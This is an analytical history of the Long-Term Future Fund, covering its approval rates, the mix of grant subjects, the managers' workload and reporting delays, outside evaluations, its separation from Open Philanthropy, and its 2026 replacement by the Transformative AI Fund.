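The figure that looks worst for the fund is its approval rate between August and December 2021, when the managers approved 54 per cent of the applications that passed the first screening. The equivalent share was 26 per cent in the March round and between 15 and 30 per cent in 2020.

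These rates depend on how many applications the managers reject at the start, and they did not publish that number for late 2021. If they had rejected 83 of the March applications at that stage instead of 33, the same 25 grants would have produced a rate of 54 per cent. Stricter screening would therefore explain the whole rise only if it removed almost two-thirds of applications. The mix of applicants may also have changed, since EA Funds was now asking for suggestions and more past recipients were returning for further money. The bar may well have dropped somewhat in the second half of the year, but the published figures are not enough to tell whether it did.

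### How much did the new committee change?

Applications began to rise before Bergal took over from Wage as chair. In November 2020, the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) received three times as many applications as in the previous round, and twice as many high-scoring ones. The managers thought the main cause was better publicity, especially through the job board and newsletter of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Spending rose much less in that round, from $394,200 to at most $505,000, but tripled in the next, the first under Bergal.

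Vollmer said that EA Funds had done much more promotion before that round, and that several of the grants came from approaching particular people. Applicants were also asking for higher salaries, longer periods and larger projects. The EA Infrastructure Fund grew similarly that spring. Its applications doubled to 79, its grants tripled to 25, and its spending tripled to about $1.2 million. It also had new managers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of new people from that of publicity, but it suggests that the growth did not depend on exactly who sat on the LTFF's committee.

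The subjects the fund supported are a better test, because critics had expected a committee of AI specialists to favour AI. The table below covers every grant listed in the six payout reports. A grant counts as AI if the project itself was about AI, even if it also covered another subject.

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants listed | 35 | 77 |
| AI grants | 21 (60%) | 41 (53%) |
| AI share of the money | 66% | 67% |
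| Pandemic and biosecurity grants | 2 (6%) | 11 (14%) |
| Pandemic and biosecurity share of the money | 3% | 13% |

Some cases are borderline, such as the $80,000 grant to Logan Strohl, which the table leaves out. Strohl was developing a method for thinking about confusing questions and hoped that alignment researchers would use it. Including the grant would raise AI's share of the 2021 money to 69 per cent, so the share barely changed in 2021 whether or not the grant is counted.

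Funding for work on pandemics grew from about $40,000 to $556,000, although none of the regular managers specialised in it. Of this, $250,000 went to Kristaps Zilgalvis for a biology degree at the University of California San Diego. Bergal recommended the grant although she worried that paying for undergraduate degrees attracts people who only pretend to care about the cause. Another $100,000 went to NOVID, an app that warns users when an infection is getting close in their network of contacts, and the fund hoped to get all of it back. The other nine grants came to about $206,000, nearly twice the $114,000 that a commenter had counted for pandemics over the fund's whole history up to December 2020.

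## How well did the new arrangement hold up?

Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund kept growing for two years after Bergal became chair, and by 2023 the managers could not keep up. Bergal admitted this in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, which she posted on 2 August 2023 as she prepared to step down. In 2020 the fund had received 211 applications and made 34 grants. Between March 2022 and March 2023 it received 878 applications and made 263 grants, worth about $9.1 million. She still thought the fund had done a lot of good and had no particular reason to think its choices had got worse, and her regrets were mostly about how it treated applicants.

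The managers took a median of 29 days to reply between January 2022 and April 2023, though they had originally aimed for 21 days in most cases. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, which Bergal called very unstable, but a mean so far above the median suggests that some applicants waited for months. Bergal accepted a fair share of the blame for the delays.

### Rolling applications and part-time managers

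Most managers worked on the fund 3 to 10 hours a week alongside another job. EA Funds asked for at least five, but Bergal said people often worked less, and nobody formally managed them. EA Funds had one full-time employee, Caleb Parikh, who ran the whole platform.

Fixed rounds suited people like this because they knew months ahead when they would be busy. But some applicants could not wait for the next deadline, and the fund started to hear from them once people could apply at any time. Bergal believed that other funders missed many of these applicants because those funders either had no rolling applications or supported a narrower range of work. She guessed that the change had considerably increased the fund's impact.

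But each application now came with its own deadline, so managers had to keep track of many dates and find time every week. They also had more applications to read, as the monthly average rose from 35 in late 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023 (Bergal, Linchuan Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*).

Because there were so few managers, usually only one looked at each application, with Bergal as second reader. She spent longest on applications handled by newcomers, and there were always newcomers because managers kept leaving. She wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". The change hurt the quality of decisions as well as morale, since the 2020 committee had relied on several colleagues scoring each proposal to catch one manager's mistakes.

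In November 2022 the crypto exchange FTX collapsed, and the FTX Future Fund, a large new funder of similar projects, shut down. More people then applied to the LTFF, and each decision became harder because the field had less money and rejected applicants had fewer other funders to approach. One manager, Rebecca Kagan, sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the charity that legally housed EA Funds, and was busy with the aftermath.

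The managers raised their bar for funding at the end of 2022. Judging by their own scores, they would have rejected 28 per cent of that year's earlier grants under the new standard. By July 2023 they had $993,000 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month, so they put on hold roughly the weakest 40 per cent of the grants that still cleared the bar. They did not tell everyone affected. One April applicant wrote on the forum that two emails had gone unanswered, and received an apology there.

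Bergal considered going back to rounds, or giving each manager a separate budget, but decided to work only on hiring, which was also difficult. Good candidates preferred their own work, and she was not convinced that people doing good research should do grantmaking, which made her a poor recruiter. When the fund took on people she thought were weaker, she couldn't tell how much to trust their summaries and felt she had to read the full applications herself.

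A commenter from SoGive, a charity that had run a small grants programme, suggested that junior staff do most of the early work. Parikh doubted that this would scale from SoGive's 26 or so applicants to the roughly 1,000 the LTFF received in a year.

### Fewer reports for donors

The managers' explanations of their grants also came late. They did not publish their report on the last months of 2021 until 18 August 2022. In a comment on the report, forum user Evan Gaensbauer asked why it had taken more than eight months. He said he had met dozens of people who hesitated to apply because they knew too little to judge whether it was worth the effort.

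Parikh answered that writing reports took time from making grants, and he wanted to protect the part-time managers' hours. He added that the fund had less need to be transparent when Open Philanthropy supplied much of its money. He was also puzzled that anyone would hesitate over a form that took less than an hour, but another commenter knew someone who had probably spent more than 30 hours on it.

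Nearly a year passed before the next detailed report, which covered 16 months and 327 grants. Bergal had stopped requiring such reports, and EA Funds had set up a public database of grants instead. She had hoped that managers would publish their reasoning on their own initiative, but in hindsight thought it obvious that they wouldn't unless she actively encouraged them.

Bergal said that detailed reports help applicants and other grantmakers learn how to judge projects, but that the time spent writing them could go into making more good grants. She had always cared more about the grants, so she thought the move away from detailed reports was right, though several people had told her they were disappointed. She defended optional public reporting on the same grounds, saying it had brought in better applications. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11 per cent of the money the managers recommended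 went to grants with no public report.

One commenter objected that she had left out fundraising. When a foundation has a single donor, that donor can still find out where an anonymous grant went, but the LTFF raised money from the public, and its donors could not. The objection is a good one, and Parikh had partly conceded it when he told Gaensbauer that the need for transparency depended on who was paying. Bergal expected more frequent reports as the fund began to raise more money independently.

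### Money within a social circle

Kagan had left because of her work on the Effective Ventures board. In a reply to Bergal's *Reflections*, she said she had not come back because she had become sceptical of a system that "moved money primarily within existing social circles" with relatively little supervision.

Kagan blamed the shortage of time. A manager with only a few spare hours relies on personal contacts and other people's impressions, which favours applicants the managers already know. Large new organisations and unfamiliar ideas take the longest to evaluate, so the managers tended to fund individuals instead, or to rely on Open Philanthropy's opinion. She wanted EA Funds to hire people with more time and less expertise, search for them more widely, and train and supervise them.

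Two months later, Linchuan Zhang, Parikh and Bergal (2023) were more favourable, writing in *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair* that the open application form had connected the fund with excellent people who had no existing network. Both accounts could be true, because an open form can bring in new applicants without changing whom a busy manager trusts. The managers could have tested Kagan's claim by comparing approval rates for strangers and for people they knew, but neither side offered such figures. Still, Kagan had made these decisions herself, and EA Funds had also recruited its 2021 managers through personal recommendations.

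Bergal disagreed about expertise. She had seen weaker evaluators recommend rejecting grants she thought could be really good, or overlook something that made a grant bad. She was fairly confident that a lower hiring bar would mean worse grants, but conceded that faster decisions might be worth some loss of quality.

### Did the grants work?

The most detailed outside review, Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), covers grants from the old committee's November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. Recipients had had at least two years to produce something by the time of the review. Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager in spring 2021, suggested the review to Sempere, who had received a grant from the fund.

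| Sempere's judgement | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere could judge 17 of the 23 grants, and 11 of those did at least as well as he expected. One of the best was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. Miles's average views had risen from about 20,000 to 107,000, though Sempere could not tell whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors. Recipients who had already done similar work seemed to do significantly better than the rest.

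Sempere mostly relied on brief searches of Google and two forums. When he followed up on some of the recipients he had found little about, he learned that several had done work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He found the success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might show that the managers were taking about the right amount of risk. One reader's first reaction was that results this positive meant the managers were too cautious.

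Only one member of the committee that made those grants, Habryka, was still serving in 2021, so the review offers little evidence about Bergal's team. Most of the public evidence on the later grants comes from the managers themselves. Bergal's list of "great" grants included the forecasting tournament and David Krueger's lab, both from 2021. Zhang, who joined in January 2022, was less certain about a $200,000 grant to Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. He thought the team was excellent, but by June 2023 he had grown "more confused" about the grant's value, partly because money had become much scarcer.

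Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, examined the fund in 2023 and recommended it. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that the fund had good applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them. The researchers wanted faster replies and better records of the managers' reasoning, and attributed both weaknesses mainly to the growth in applications.

The endorsement was cautious. The researchers spent about ten working days on each organisation they evaluated, and one of their main reasons was that they knew of no clearly better option for donors. They also acknowledged conflicts of interest. Giving What We Can was then part of Effective Ventures, as was EA Funds. According to *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators*, they had not evaluated the fund again by then.

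### Separating from Open Philanthropy

By 2023 the fund depended heavily on Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 45 per cent of its money in 2022. Bergal still worked there, and so did Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund. Claire Zabel supervised both of them at Open Philanthropy and, as a board member of Effective Ventures, regularly advised Parikh.

*EA Funds organisational update* (August 2023) sets out Parikh's plan to separate EA Funds from Open Philanthropy. Parikh wrote that several managers had wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight than either he or Open Philanthropy's own grantmaker thought necessary. Gooen had warned of this kind of deference in 2021, when EA Funds judged that the benefits of Bergal's two jobs outweighed the downsides. Parikh planned for both chairs to step down and thought EA Funds was unlikely to allow the same combination of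 jobs again.

With the FTX Future Fund gone, he and Open Philanthropy wanted another funder that was visibly independent, so that small projects would rely less on a single funder and people would feel freer to disagree with that funder. For six months, Open Philanthropy would give $2 for every $1 that others donated to the LTFF, up to $3.5 million.

Parikh expected about $120,000 a month in donations, or $360,000 with the match. The managers thought they could spend $1 million a month well, so at that rate they would have to turn down about $640,000 worth of good projects every month. By 21 December, donors had given the $1.75 million needed to use up the whole match, compared with the $720,000 Parikh had forecast for the full six months. By 2025, Open Philanthropy was paying for EA Funds' operations but not its grants.

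### The search for a full-time chair

Gleave, Hubinger and Kagan had all left by August 2023. The regular managers were then Bergal, Habryka, Zhang and Parikh. They were joined by five guests, including Daniel Eth from the 2021 guest round.

On 5 October the fund advertised for a full-time chair, at a salary of $120,000 to $240,000 a year. In the advertisement, Zhang and colleagues admitted to "significant strategic confusion". The managers disagreed about how far to concentrate on AI, whether to oppose the big AI companies more directly, and how useful independent research is, which Gleave and Habryka had already argued about in 2020.

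EA Funds finished assessing a first batch of candidates in November but did not announce an appointment. Parikh became chair while continuing to run EA Funds, so the fund again had a chair with another demanding job. In December 2025, a commenter on the old advertisement asked whether anyone had been hired and received no reply.

Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported that the managers paid out 141 grants, worth $5.4 million, between May 2023 and March 2024. The managers accepted 19 per cent of applications, down from 37 per cent over the previous 16 months. In December 2024, Zhang was still appealing to donors in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF*, arguing that the fund needed well over $1 million a year to support researchers outside the major AI companies and to remain independent of those companies.

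Effective Ventures was by then closing down. Parikh, Zachary Robinson and Oscar Howie explained in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* (2025) that EA Funds handled more than $10 million a year with two full-time employees, and would be more reliable inside the Centre for Effective Altruism. The move paused the processing of new grants for two months. They also warned donors that they might rename a fund if its staff changed significantly, which they thought most likely for the LTFF.

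### Closure and a full-time team

EA Funds announced the LTFF's closure and a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, on 11 August 2026, according to the forum's *Transformative AI Fund* (2026) page. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Parikh explained that he and the other managers had found work they considered more valuable. Habryka, for example, had started Lightcone Commons, a programme that pools money from several donors. Other funders had also begun making many small AI safety grants, which few had done when the LTFF began.

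Another reason Parikh gave was that some of the grants he was keenest on, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to political advocacy, created legal or reputational risks for the Centre. He had therefore found himself limiting which grants he would consider. He thought this limit was a reasonable choice for the Centre, but he did not want to work under it.

He agreed with part of the case for full-time staff, that small grants need people with dedicated time. But he doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep understanding of a field that would lead to much better grants. The LTFF had relied on people who spent most of their week doing the kind of work they funded, and he still saw value in that.

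The managers chose not to pass on the fund's name, because they thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people. They planned to direct up to three-quarters of the remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, and to give the rest to the new fund. The new fund's seed grant was about $1 million, which implies the LTFF had roughly $4 million left.

Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, runs the new fund full-time and planned to hire a full-time colleague. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page, the fund typically makes grants of $10,000 to $150,000 and always accepts applications. It supports work on pandemics and nuclear weapons only where they overlap with AI. Lundin promised quarterly reports that include private grants in their totals, but would not commit to a response time until the team could be sure of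 meeting it.

Giving What We Can decided that its 2023 recommendation could not carry over to a fund with a new team and a different scope. It said in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that EA Funds had agreed to a fresh evaluation in early 2027.
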